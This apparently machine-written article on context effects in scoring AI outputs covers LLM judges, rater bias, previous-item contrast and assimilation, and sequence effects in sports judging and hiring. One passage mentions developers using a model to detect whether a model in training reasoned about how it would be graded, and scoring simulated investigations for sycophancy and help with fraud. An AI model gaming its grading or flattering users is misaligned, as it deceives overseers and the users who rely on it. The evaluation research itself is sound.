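# Context effects on standalone evaluations of AI behaviour

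## Scoring one AI output at a time, and what should not affect the score

A standalone judgment is a score or verdict on one item by itself, such as 7 out of 10 for a chatbot's answer or "harmful" for a comment on social media. AI developers and researchers collect very large numbers of these judgments from people and AI models. They use them to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, to track how it changes during training, and to produce the training signal. The score should depend only on the output, but often it doesn't. A rater who has just read a superb answer may give the next one a lower score, and an answer may be scored differently if it comes hundredth in a session rather than first. A context effect is a change in the judgment of the same item caused by other items, earlier verdicts or the item's place in the order.

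### Who gives the scores

Paid raters do some of the evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, mentions crowd workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Experts evaluate answers in harder subjects. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 224 high-school mathematics answers against a rubric, a list of what earns points, and then checked AI graders against those marks.

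LLM judges, large language models that score or classify outputs, now do much of the scoring at scale. Some return only a verdict. For GPT-5, OpenAI had LLM graders check each response against its policies and record whether it was "not_unsafe". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar measure, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. Other judges work through a checklist. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, consists of 5,000 conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes how GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion and how the points add up to a score. Anthropic has one model answer yes or no to whether the model under training, in its training transcripts, reasoned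 about how it would be graded. Another model scores about 4,100 simulated investigations on several dozen dimensions, including sycophancy and help with fraud.

### Scores and choices

The other common way to collect judgments is to show two outputs and ask which is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt of each kind. In the standalone prompt, the judge rates the quality of one response with an integer from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. In the comparison prompt, it sees two responses to the same question and answers A, B or tie. The standalone prompt does not describe what a 40 or an 80 looks like, so the judge has to get its scale from elsewhere, and an obvious source is whatever else it has seen.

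In a comparison, each output gives the evaluator a reference point for judging the other, and *SCAN* (2025) cites earlier work that found comparisons typically more reliable than standalone scores. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models under test, so ten models need 45 comparisons per question and a hundred need 4,950. A comparison also cannot show that both outputs are dangerous. Developers need a verdict on an individual response when they check whether it breaks a policy, or when they train a reward model, which is a model whose scores steer the training of another. Mao and colleagues call standalone scoring indispensable for such uses.

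Choices between two outputs also have distortions, including a bias towards one of the two positions. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses, rewrote the one that a judge had liked less so that it sounded more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. Across four open-weight models, the preference flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons, compared with 9% when the judge scored each response by itself. This favours standalone scores, but each scoring prompt held only one response, so the experiment could not have detected an effect of other items on the score.

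### Separability

All these uses of standalone scores rest on an assumption that people seldom write down. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, give it a name and a definition. A judge is separable if its verdict on an item is the same whatever other items accompany it and wherever it stands among them. In symbols, with Y for the verdict,

Y(item, context) = Y(item, other context)

for every item and every pair of contexts. Xie and Alanwar study LLM judges that grade a batch, here a set of items in one prompt. For such a judge the context of an item consists of its slot in the prompt, the items that share the prompt with it, and the order of those neighbours; the paper measures how much each contributes to changed verdicts. For a human rater the context is at least the whole session.

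Separability includes the "no interference" assumption from causal inference, which says that treating one unit doesn't affect the outcomes of others. A vaccine trial violates this assumption if vaccinating one person also protects their neighbours. Separability is stricter because it also requires that an item's position in the batch not affect its score. Separability is also different from accuracy. A judge that gives every output a 5 is perfectly separable but useless, and a judge whose scores are right on average can still score the same item differently from one batch to the next.

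A model can grade the same answer differently alone and in a batch. In one example, a human grader had marked a student's short biology answer about an organism's range of tolerance and optimum condition as correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, also graded it "correct" when it saw the answer alone, with a probability of 0.97. In a random batch with 24 other answers, the same model graded it "partial", with a probability of 1.00. It graded the answer "partial" again in a second random batch and "correct" in a third. Rewording the instruction or renaming the item labels did not change the verdict in the first batch. Xie and Alanwar chose this answer as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is general. A language model of the usual design writes its verdicts from left to right. When it grades the twelfth item, it has already processed the other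 24 answers and its own first eleven verdicts, and nothing in its architecture prevents them from affecting the twelfth.

Four things can break separability:

- **The previous item.** The score can move away from what came just before, so that a good answer makes the next one look worse (contrast), or towards it, so that a high score pulls the next one up (assimilation).
- **The set of items.** Raters apply a scale against a reference range, the spread of items they have seen or expect. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, imagine a worker who judges whether products match the search "paella pan". After a run of products that have nothing to do with kitchens, an ordinary saucepan may pass as relevant. Among real paella pans it would be less likely to.
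- **The position.** Scores can rise or fall steadily from the start of a session to its end, which is position drift.
- **The rater's state.** People tire, get bored, and learn. Draws and colleagues give the case of a worker who has to label 50 products without knowing the number in advance, and whose work may get worse towards the end. An LLM judge does not tire, but its state includes all the text in its prompt, and *AMEL* (2026) documents shifts in yes/no verdicts that come from earlier turns of the same conversation.

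The four overlap. The saucepan both follows an unrelated product and belongs to a set of unrelated products, and a tired rater is usually late in the session.

### A simple model of one score

A small formula helps to keep them apart:

score = quality + leniency + b × (quality of previous item − average quality) + position term + noise

The score should measure quality. Leniency is a constant for each rater. The coefficient b gives the strength of the previous item's effect, and is negative for contrast and positive for assimilation. For a separable judge, b is zero and there is no position term. The formula leaves out the reference range, which can stretch or squeeze the whole scale rather than just adding a number to one score.

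Take an answer worth 6 on a ten-point scale, in a set whose average is 5, and set leniency, position and noise to zero for the moment. Suppose that b is −0.25. After an answer worth 9, the score is 6 − 0.25 × (9 − 5) = 5. After an answer worth 2, it is 6 − 0.25 × (2 − 5) = 6.75. With assimilation of the same strength the two scores are 7 and 5.25. If the pass mark is 6, the verdict depends on the neighbour:

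| Previous-item coefficient b | Score after a 9 | Score after a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (contrast) | 5, fail | 6.75, pass |
| 0 (separable) | 6, pass | 6, pass |
| +0.25 (assimilation) | 7, pass | 5.25, fail |

If the previous item can be worth anything from 0 to 10, a coefficient of this size moves a score by at most 1.25 points, so only answers worth between about 4.75 and 7.25 can cross the pass mark. These borderline cases are often the ones that somebody wanted judged carefully.

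The position term works in the same way. A drift of only −0.02 per item adds up to about a point by the fiftieth item, enough to fail an answer that would have passed comfortably at the start.

### Leniency and noise

Two raters can disagree about an output without any context effect, because one may be stricter. If the rater in the contrast example were one point more lenient, the scores would be 6 and 7.75. Both would now pass, but the gap between them would still be 1.75. A context effect is a difference between the scores the same rater gives the same item in different contexts. Leniency doesn't change that difference because it shifts all of the rater's scores by the same amount.

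Psychometricians have long had models for rater leniency. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to human and LLM ratings of text summaries. The log-odds that a rater picks one category rather than the category just below it equal the quality of the summary, minus the severity of the rater, minus the difficulty of the dimension (some aspects of a summary earn high marks less easily), minus a threshold for that step of the scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same family of models to ratings of hate speech. Each rater gets one severity value, and the equation has no term for what the rater saw before. If a rater's batch happened to consist of vile comments and their standard shifted as a result, the model's estimate of their severity would probably include that shift.

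A change in leniency can itself be a context effect if the other items being judged cause it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered "true" to more rubric criteria when it judged them together than when it judged them one at a time, and the increase was larger for criteria early and midway in the list than for those near the end. By contrast, OpenAI warns that scores from its older system cards are not directly comparable with new ones because graders, policies and datasets change. Score differences caused by those changes are not context effects, because they don't come from neighbouring items.

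Noise is the variation in scores that remains when nothing identifiable has changed. When Mao and colleagues had a second person mark 50 of the mathematics answers with the same rubric, the two marks matched exactly in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more. These figures are a useful benchmark for ordinary disagreement, though they combine noise, leniency and any context effects on the two markers.

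*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that running the same prompt twice through an LLM judge measures only the randomness of text generation, because the wording of the instruction stays fixed. The same reasoning applies to context. A judge that reads the same batch in the same order may well repeat its context effects and so look reliable. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), evaluations with LLM judges understate their uncertainty when they report any. Xie and Alanwar add that the frameworks for sorting this uncertainty into sources cover the choice of judge, the wording and the sampling temperature, but not the make-up of the batch. Their own test therefore counts how many verdicts change after a trivial edit, such as renaming the labels, and how many change after a change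 of batch, and attributes only the excess in the second count to context.

### Why the order has to be random

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, look for the previous-item effect with a regression. They predict a worker's score from the score that the worker gave to the item before and from a "gold" score, usually by experts, that stands for the item's true quality:

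score = β0 + β1 × previous score + β2 × gold score + noise

If workers judge each item on its own, β1 is zero. Any other value means serial correlation, a statistical link between a worker's consecutive verdicts after controlling for item quality.

A gold score never captures quality perfectly. Suppose a rater works through twenty outputs of a strong model and then twenty of a weak one. Good answers follow good answers, so even a separable rater gives scores that resemble the ones before them. The regression assigns to β1 whatever part of the quality difference the gold score misses. Shuffling the outputs removes this problem, because an output's quality is then practically unrelated to what came before it.

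Shuffling the items does not help much if every rater gets the same order, which Mathur and colleagues describe as normal practice in crowdsourcing. Item 40 then always comes fortieth, after item 39, and adding raters cannot separate its quality from the effect of its context. The shared order can also bias the gold score. For a set of machine translations, the researchers used the average score from at least fifteen crowd workers in place of expert scores. Those workers all saw the same sequence, so the average probably contains some of the bias it should control for, and the estimate of β1 may be too small. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order.

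To test LLM judges, Xie and Alanwar repeatedly assign the same items to random batches and compare the decisions. If an item is judged "harmful" in 90% of possible contexts, its verdicts in two independent random contexts will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Apart from numerical noise, the expected share of changed decisions is zero only if the decisions are separable, meaning that an item's verdict doesn't depend on its context.

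Randomising the order of items can show that context affects scores, but identifying the cause is harder because different processes can produce the same serial correlation. A negative β1 is consistent with both contrast and the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a "yes" is due after a run of "no", which earlier research found in loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires. Contrast depends on the quality of the previous item, while the gambler's fallacy depends on the previous verdict. Good items mostly get good verdicts, so quality and verdict are correlated in ordinary data, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

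A positive β1 is consistent with assimilation, but a rater who slowly becomes harsher also gives neighbouring items similar scores, even if the previous item has no influence. Differences in leniency have the same effect when an analyst pools scores across raters. If the variance in leniency between raters equals the noise variance within each rater's scores, consecutive scores correlate at 0.5 after controlling for quality, even with no context effect. Subtracting each rater's average score corrects for leniency but introduces a small negative correlation of −1/(n − 1) in a session of n items, or about −0.05 for twenty items.

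Careless raters can hide an effect. In one of the datasets that Mathur and colleagues analysed, workers decided which of two events had happened first. Across all workers, β1 was +0.20, which was not distinguishable from zero. After the researchers dropped workers who had given every item the same label, β1 was −0.51 and highly significant. A coefficient near zero is therefore weak evidence of separability, because opposite tendencies may be cancelling out.

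Researchers can tell the causes apart by changing one and holding the others fixed. Xie and Alanwar do this with a language model judge. They stop it just before it writes a verdict and replace its earlier verdicts while keeping the neighbouring items' texts. In a separate run, they replace the texts and keep the verdicts. Researchers cannot edit a person's memory of earlier verdicts, so studies of human raters have to look for cases where the verdict on the previous item did not match its quality.

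## How the item just seen raises or lowers the next score

*Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) defines assimilation as a judgment that moves closer to an earlier judgment on the scale "than it otherwise would have been". Contrast is a move further away. Both are defined relative to the score the item would have got after something else, so two 8s in a row are not a sign of assimilation if both items deserved an 8.

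In practice, researchers mostly estimate whether a better previous item raises or lowers the next score on average, which is the coefficient b from the formula above. This differs slightly from the earlier definition, and the two can give different results. For example, if b is +0.25 and the average is 5, an answer worth 6 that follows one worth 5.5 scores 6.125. The score has moved away from 5.5 even though b is positive.

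### The similarity account

Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, recalls taking seven oral exams with two friends, always on the same day and one after the other. The examiners let them choose the order. If the best of the three went first, the others might benefit from the good impression or look worse by comparison. They tried both orders, with mixed results, and never settled which was better.

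*Comparison processes in social judgment* (Mussweiler, 2003) gives the most influential explanation. A judge who has just seen one performance uses it as a standard for the next, and quickly forms an impression that the two are alike or different. The judge then looks for evidence that fits this impression, and that evidence comes to mind when they choose a score. After reading an excellent answer, a judge looking for similarities will notice that the next one is also clearly organised and score it higher, while a judge looking for differences will notice that it lacks an example and score it lower. Mussweiler proposes that judges look for similarities by default.

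Haar tested this by having people play a teacher and grade two students from written or recorded exams. The first student did well or badly. Before grading, participants did a task, presented as unrelated, that got them used to looking for either similarities or differences. Assimilation was more likely after the similarity task and contrast after the difference task, and across three experiments assimilation was stronger. In later experiments, participants questioned simulated students themselves. They asked harder questions of students they expected to do well, mostly early in the exam, before the answers could correct that expectation. This supports the middle step of the account, the search for evidence that fits a first impression.

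These experiments show that a judge's focus can determine whether the previous item raises or lowers the next score. But predicting the direction in an ordinary rating task requires knowing which focus raters adopt when nobody sets it for them. Judged sports offer a test, since experts score many performances in a row and the scores are public.

### Gymnastics

*Olympic medals as fruits of comparison* (Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner, 2006) compared each gymnast's score at the 2004 Athens Games with the score of the gymnast before. Gymnasts tended to score higher when the previous gymnast had scored well. In follow-up experiments, students and experienced gymnastics judges scored a single pair of routines. The researchers either used a priming task like Haar's or changed the apparent nationalities of the two gymnasts. As the account predicts, similarity led to assimilation and difference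 led to contrast.

The Olympic evidence is weak because the gymnasts did not perform in random order, and sorting gymnasts by ability produces a positive correlation by itself. Rotthoff (2020), in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, attributes the order to a tradition of putting the best qualifiers last in finals. Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2020), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, found no such pattern in the 2009 finals, where the order was drawn by lot, but they too consider the 2004 order non-random and note that Damisch and colleagues acknowledged the problem. The laboratory experiments don't have this flaw.

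Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, separated two questions that earlier work had often treated as one: whether the previous routine affects a score, and whether scores rise over the whole event. The data came from the qualification round of the 2009 World Championships in London, which had no team contest to influence the starting order. The previous routine had no detectable effect. Scores did rise through the event, mainly because gymnasts in the first session of the day, about a quarter of the sample, scored lower. After that, the session made no difference. Rotthoff explains that execution scores are capped at 10, so judges hold back their top marks early on in case a better gymnast appears. In the 2013 championships, with 1,239 routines, Rotthoff again found no effect of the previous routine, and the rise disappeared after controlling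 for the difficulty of the routines.

Joustra and colleagues object that coaches can still influence the order in a qualification round, and that strong gymnasts may not try their hardest in it. They therefore used only finals with an order drawn by lot, from 18 tournaments between 2009 and 2017. For the 1,254 routines that had a predecessor, an increase of one standard deviation in the previous score went with a change of −0.013 standard deviations in the next, with a standard error of 0.028. That leaves room for an effect between about −0.07 and +0.04. (They did find an advantage for women who performed later, one of several results on running order in sport.)

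This is the best evidence on gymnastics, and it shows little or no effect of the previous routine on the official score. Individual judges may still be affected. The official score is an average that excludes the highest and lowest marks, so one judge's assimilation could cancel out another's contrast. But the finalists in these tournaments were about as similar to each other as those in Athens, so according to the similarity account their scores should have assimilated.

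### Synchronised diving

Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, predicted assimilation before looking at the data, which makes this the most informative test of the account. Kramer expected assimilation because synchronised divers are the same sex and about the same age, wear similar clothes, and perform many of the same dives. Partners also try to be identical, which might prompt the judges to look for similarities.

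The data were 3,872 scores from the eight finals at the 2012 and 2016 Games. Eight pairs compete in each final, and eleven judges score every dive from 0 to 10. A computer draws the order for the first round, and it stays the same for the other four or five. Over whole events, the correlation between a judge's consecutive scores was positive, from 0.04 to 0.29, but this was misleading because dives get harder in later rounds and scores fall, which is enough to make neighbouring scores alike. When Kramer calculated a separate correlation for each judge in each round, the average was between −0.19 and −0.36 in six of the events and zero in the other two, both women's events in Rio. Controlling for dive difficulty changed most of these figures little.

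Kramer concluded that the judges showed contrast, and suggested that judges of synchronised diving, who look for small differences between partners, may carry this habit over to comparing one pair with the next. That is plausible, but before the analysis the same feature of the sport had been a reason to expect assimilation, so it does not predict the direction of the effect. Kramer analysed all eleven judges together, but the data would allow a sharper test. Five of the judges score synchronisation, while the other six each watch the technique of one diver and have no reason to compare partners. If comparing partners causes the contrast, it should be stronger among the five.

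There may also be only modest contrast to explain, or none. A correlation within one round measures each dive against the round's average, which introduces the small negative correlation of −1/(n − 1) described earlier. With eight dives, this is about −0.14 even if the judges are perfectly separable. The eight events average −0.21, with a standard error of about 0.05 estimated from the variation between events, so the average is only about 1.3 standard errors from −0.14. The fixed order adds to the uncertainty, because a strong pair that happens to precede a weak one does so in every round. There were only eight random orders, one per event, and Kramer had no separate measure of how good each pair was.

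### When quality and score push in opposite directions

Another limitation of the sports studies is that they use the previous score to represent everything about the previous performance, so they do not separate two possible influences on the judge. The previous performance may make the next one look better or worse by comparison, which psychologists call a perceptual bias. The judge's previous decision may also have an effect, since someone who has just chosen an 8 may be inclined to choose something near 8 again. Psychologists call this a response bias.

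In *Sequential Effects in Facial Attractiveness Judgments Using Cross-Classified Models* (2020), Kramer and Jones tried to separate the effect of the previous score from the effect of the previous face. In their first experiment, 36 students rated the attractiveness of 100 faces from 0 to 9, each in a different random order. Kramer and Jones used the average rating from an earlier group of 41 people as the measure of each face's quality. In a regression that included both predictors, the coefficient was +0.23 for the previous score and −0.14 for the previous face's quality. This suggests that ratings moved toward the previous score (assimilation) and away from the previous face's quality (contrast).

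The two predictors had a correlation of 0.59, and each extra point of quality raised the score a face received by 0.87 points. Taking the coefficients at face value, this is what three kinds of previous face would do to the next score:

| Previous face | Effect of its quality | Effect of its score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points above average, scored 1.74 above average as expected | −0.28 | +0.40 | +0.12 |
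| 2 points above average, given only an average score | −0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Average, scored 2 points too high | 0 | +0.46 | +0.46 |

Most faces are like the one in the top row, where the two influences nearly cancel. A regression on only the previous face's quality should therefore give a coefficient of 0.23 × 0.87 − 0.14, or about +0.06 per point. Kramer and Jones got +0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. When they used only the previous score, they got +0.18. An analyst who ran only the first regression would report no effect, and one who ran only the second would report assimilation, so both would miss the contrast effect.

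Kramer and Jones themselves don't trust the contrast. They argue that putting two such closely related predictors into one regression can produce a false effect in the opposite direction, and they call the combined results uninterpretable. This seems too strong. Correlated predictors make estimates less precise, but imprecision was not obviously the problem here. The coefficients for the previous face's quality were too consistent across five experiments to be noise: −0.14, −0.13, −0.04, −0.14 and −0.17, with standard errors of about 0.03.

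A better reason for doubt is that the apparent pair of opposing influences could come largely from drift in the rater's mood. Suppose that a student's leniency drifts slowly and that the previous face has no influence on the next score. If the student scored the last face two points higher than its quality warranted, they are probably in a generous phase, and the next score will be high as well. The gap between the previous score and the score expected from that face's quality therefore predicts the next score. In a regression, this produces a positive coefficient for the previous score and a negative one for the previous face's quality. With +0.23 for the score, the coefficient for quality would be −0.23 × 0.87, or −0.20, which is even more negative than the −0.14 in the data.

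An experiment can separate the effect of the previous item from that of the previous response by removing one of them. Kramer and Pustelnik, in *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments* (2021), showed 62 volunteers a face for three seconds without asking for a rating, and then had them rate a second face. Each extra point of attractiveness in the first face lowered the rating of the second by 0.14 points (standard error 0.04). Because participants hadn't rated the first face, neither an earlier response nor a drift in leniency can explain this. In a second task, participants saw no first face, but clicked on a number that the screen told them to choose and then rated a face. The number had almost no effect on the rating (+0.02 per point).

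So contrast with the previous face does occur, at least under these conditions. The case for assimilation to the previous decision is less clear, since clicking on a number as instructed involves no decision about quality. Reluctance to move the cursor is an unlikely cause, because the link with the previous score remained in Kramer and Jones's last experiment, where they arranged the response buttons in a circle and moved the cursor back to the centre before each face. In two other experiments, the next face was visible during the current rating and had no effect on it.

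When the order is random, a regression on the previous item's quality that leaves out its score gives the total effect of putting a better item first. That total is enough to measure how much the order distorts the scores, but anyone planning to change the procedure needs separate estimates of contrast with the previous item and assimilation to the previous decision. If the two effects offset each other, showing raters an excellent sample answer without asking them to score it would lower their next scores, because the contrast would remain without the assimilation.

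### Contrast in online reviews

Vinson and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in 2.2 million reviews of businesses on Yelp and more than four million reviews of films and television on Amazon. They compared each rating with the average of the same person's other ratings, and checked whether the difference depended on what that person had given before. On both sites, the next rating was about 0.16 stars lower, relative to the reviewer's average, for every extra star in the previous review. The effect faded with distance, to less than 0.03 stars on Yelp and about 0.01 on Amazon for a review seven back. A one-star review raised the next rating by more than a five-star review lowered it.

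Some of this contrast is built into the calculation, because the average that Vinson and colleagues subtract from each rating includes the previous rating. For a person with five reviews, the previous one makes up a quarter of that average, so a high previous rating automatically lowers the remainder. The calculation may also partly explain the fading, because only people with at least eight reviews can have one seven places back, and each rating has less weight in their averages. On Yelp, the number of usable reviews falls from 1.7 million at a distance of one to 870,000 at a distance of seven. As a check, they shuffled the reviews and found no effect. But if they had paired each review with a different, randomly chosen one by the same person, the calculation alone would have produced a negative slope, so the zero result suggests that shuffling removed the artefact along with any real contrast.

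Reviewers also choose what they review. Vinson and colleagues point out that people may pick their next restaurant more carefully after a terrible meal, in which case the higher rating is deserved. The reviews are therefore weak evidence for the size of contrast. They do suggest that any influence from earlier items is mostly gone after a few more reviews, which would matter when designing a rating session.

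### Predicting the direction for a new task

Similarity would be a useful predictor if researchers measured it before scoring, for example by asking other people how alike neighbouring items are. The findings so far disagree on what it would predict. Barker's dissertation on judgments of faces treats similarity as a matter of degree, with assimilation turning into contrast as the distance from the standard grows. In *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments* (2019), people rated 40 paintings 20 times each, and assimilation was strongest when consecutive paintings were close in appeal. But *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (2023) reports that greater similarity between images increased both assimilation and contrast, so similarity may affect the size of the shifts more than their direction. Kramer and Pustelnik also found contrast, even though all their faces were of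 young white women with neutral expressions.

The time a rater spends on an item may also affect whether assimilation or contrast occurs. Kramer and Pustelnik note that studies of faces found assimilation when each face appeared for a second or less, and contrast at three seconds or more. The results for paintings fit this pattern, since each painting appeared for one second or a quarter of a second. By this rule, AI outputs that take a minute to read should produce contrast. However, Chang and colleagues (2017) found assimilation when they showed photographs for three seconds and did not ask for a response to the first of each pair.

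Student essays are closer to AI outputs than faces or dives are, but the direction of the effect on their scores differs between experiments and large examinations. According to *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017), early experiments found contrast, with college students giving mediocre essays higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. In large examinations, researchers found assimilation. The experimental raters were mostly untrained and scored only a few essays, in sequences built to be extreme, while examiners score many essays in the order they arrive. Any of these differences could explain the change in direction, as could drift in an examiner's leniency.

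Nobody can yet predict the direction of the effect from a description of the task, so finding it requires a pilot in which each rater sees the items in a separate random order and other people provide the quality scores. If some raters score every item while others view every second item without scoring it, the pilot can also separate the effect of seeing an item from the effect of scoring it. The pilot cannot be very small. With about 3,500 ratings, Kramer and Jones had a standard error of 0.03, enough to detect a shift of roughly 0.06 points for each point of difference in the previous item. With a quarter as many ratings, the smallest detectable shift would be about 0.12, close to the contrast of 0.14 that Kramer and Pustelnik found.

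## Why one "yes" makes the next less likely: evidence from hiring

In studies of how people rate faces, dives and essays, a good item sometimes raises the rating of the next one and sometimes lowers it. Large studies of professionals who make yes-or-no decisions find a more consistent pattern. Interviewers, asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires are all less likely to say yes right after saying yes, even when the merits of the cases don't justify it. Researchers disagree about the cause, and a remedy for one cause can fail against another. A coffee break might weaken the contrast between a candidate and the previous one, but it wouldn't change an interviewer's private quota of two yeses a day.

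### Four explanations

If contrast is the cause, the shift should depend on how good the previous candidate was, not just on whether they got a yes. It should also be specific to each skill, so a very articulate candidate should mainly lower the next one's mark for communication.

An evaluator who commits the gambler's fallacy expects a strong candidate to be followed by a weaker one, even before seeing the next candidate. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) adapts an earlier model in which people treat random events like balls drawn from a small urn and not put back. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, four of them good. After a good draw, three of the remaining nine are good, so the evaluator puts the chance of a good candidate at 33%. After a bad draw, four of the remaining nine are good, so the estimate is 44%. The correct figure is 40% in both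 cases.

The evaluator then combines this expectation with the interview. If the candidate's answers are three times as likely to come from a good candidate as from a bad one, the evaluator is 60% confident that the candidate is good after a good predecessor and 71% confident after a bad one, which is enough to change some verdicts. If the answers are thirty times as likely, the figures are 94% and 96%. The gambler's fallacy should therefore matter mostly in unclear cases.

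An interviewer who feels that about two candidates a day deserve a yes has an informal quota, and becomes reluctant to say yes again once two have had one. With such a quota, only the number of yeses so far that day should matter, not their order, and the pressure to keep to the quota should grow towards the end of the day.

The most benign explanation is learning: an evaluator who is unsure how high the standard should be may raise it after seeing strong candidates. If so, the order of candidates should not matter, because a strong candidate is as informative at nine o'clock as at noon. Evaluators with years of experience should also have little left to learn.

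Chen and colleagues use the last two verdicts to tell these explanations apart. In their simplest versions, the explanations make the following predictions about the chance of a yes, compared with the chance after two noes:

| Explanation | After yes, then no | After no, then yes | After two yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the previous candidate only | Same | Lower | Equally low |
| Gambler's fallacy | Slightly lower | Lower | Lowest |
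| Quota, or learning the bar | Lower | Equally low | Lowest |

The ranking for the gambler's fallacy comes from the model's imaginary urn, which refills after every three draws. The evaluator doesn't know which draw is next. With the same ten balls, the expected chance of a good candidate is about 45% after two noes, 41% after a yes and then a no, 37% after a no and then a yes, and 33% after two yeses. The differences are less clear in more complicated versions of the model. An evaluator who compares each candidate with the last two, and mostly with the latest, would produce the same ranking as the gambler's fallacy.

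### Two selection processes in Germany

The most detailed evidence from hiring comes from *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024). Its main dataset covers 29,466 interviews for a prestigious German study grant. About 48 first-year students attend each two-day workshop, where eight evaluators conduct twelve interviews each and rate candidates from 1 to 10. A rating of 8 or more is a yes vote. The other dataset covers 8,423 interviews at a large consulting company, where trained interviewers usually see three candidates a day and use a three-point scale. Neither organisation sets a quota for the day.

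Candidates don't choose their interviewers or time slots. The grant programme matches random identity numbers to a fixed timetable, and the personnel department sets the company's schedule. Radbruch and Schiprowski checked whether strong candidates tended to follow strong or weak ones, and found no sign of either.

To measure a candidate's quality, they averaged the two assessments other evaluators made of the same person. This measure is rough, with a correlation with the evaluator's own rating of only 0.36 in the grant programme and 0.25 at the company. But the other evaluators had seen different people beforehand, so their errors are unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the previous candidate.

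In the grant programme, 37% of interviews ended in a yes. A yes for the previous candidate lowered that chance by 5.7 percentage points, or about 15%. At the company, 31% of interviews ended in a yes, and a previous yes lowered the chance by 13.1 points, or about 40%. The built-in negative correlation that complicates the diving scores is unlikely to explain these drops, because Radbruch and Schiprowski controlled for the average of the evaluator's other votes, excluding the current one. With this control, if order had no effect, the previous vote would predict the current vote no better than any other vote by the same evaluator.

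The quality measure shows the same pattern. A better previous candidate lowered the next candidate's rating by about a quarter as much as an equal improvement in the next candidate's own quality would have raised it. At the company, the figure was almost half. In the grant programme, the other candidates in the session also affected the rating, whether they came earlier or later, but on average each had about a third of the previous candidate's influence. Later candidates can affect earlier ratings because evaluators finalise all ratings after the last interview. However, the candidate immediately afterwards had no extra influence. If evaluators had made their comparisons while revising their notes at the end, the candidates immediately before and after should both have had extra influence, so the previous candidate's extra effect probably arises during the interview or soon after it.

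Committees combine three assessments of each candidate, which weakens the effect of an earlier yes but doesn't remove it. Two of the three assessments can follow another candidate's interview. Each additional yes given to one of those two earlier candidates lowered the next candidate's chance of a grant or a job offer by about 20%.

### Breaks, similar candidates and longer sessions

In the grant programme, the drop after a yes was about half as large when the two interviews were at least an hour apart, and close to zero when they were on different days. At the company, the last candidate on one interview day had no detectable effect on the first candidate on the next.

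The drop also shrank as a session went on. In the grant programme, it was about 10 points in the second and third interviews and about 3 points in the last three. At the company, it was about 15 points in the second interview and 9 in the third. This can account for most of the difference between the two organisations, because the company's interviewers see only three candidates in a session and the effect is strongest early on.

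The drop after a "yes" was as large for evaluators who had attended several workshops or interview days as for beginners, and it didn't vary with training, age or managerial responsibility. This is hard to explain as evaluators learning the standard, because experienced evaluators should already know it.

Consecutive candidates affected each other more when they had more in common, such as gender or field of study. The effect depended on relative similarity. The drop after a "yes" was about 8 points if the previous candidate resembled the current one more than the candidate two places back did, and about 2 points if the previous candidate resembled the current one less. Mussweiler's similarity account links similarity to assimilation, so it would suggest the opposite, although candidates who share a gender and a degree subject don't necessarily perform alike.

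### The case for contrast through memory

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain these patterns with a model in which evaluators compare each candidate with a norm that they assemble from memory:

valuation = quality + s × (quality − norm)

The norm is an average of the earlier candidates' quality, weighted toward those who are recent or similar to the current one. The factor s grows with the gap between the current candidate's quality and the norm, because large gaps attract more attention.

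Suppose an evaluator has seen candidates worth 5, 5 and 9, in that order. If the latest gets half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the norm is 7. With s fixed at 0.25 for simplicity, a candidate worth 6 is rated 6 + 0.25 × (6 − 7) = 5.75. If the 9 had come first, the norm would have been 6 and the candidate would have been rated 6. As more candidates enter memory, the latest one loses weight, which fits the weaker effect late in a session.

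If memories compete, as the model implies, an interview in between should weaken the recall of an older one even if no extra time has passed. Radbruch and Schiprowski tested this by comparing the influence of the previous candidate with that of the candidate two back, using cases where the same 45 to 90 minutes had passed. The previous candidate still had clearly more influence.

The company also scored cognitive and non-cognitive skills separately. The next candidate's cognitive score depended more on the previous candidate's cognitive skills (a coefficient of −0.096) than on their non-cognitive skills (−0.035), as contrast predicts. The coefficients for the next non-cognitive score followed the same pattern (−0.065 for the previous candidate's non-cognitive skills and −0.035 for their cognitive skills), but that difference could be chance.

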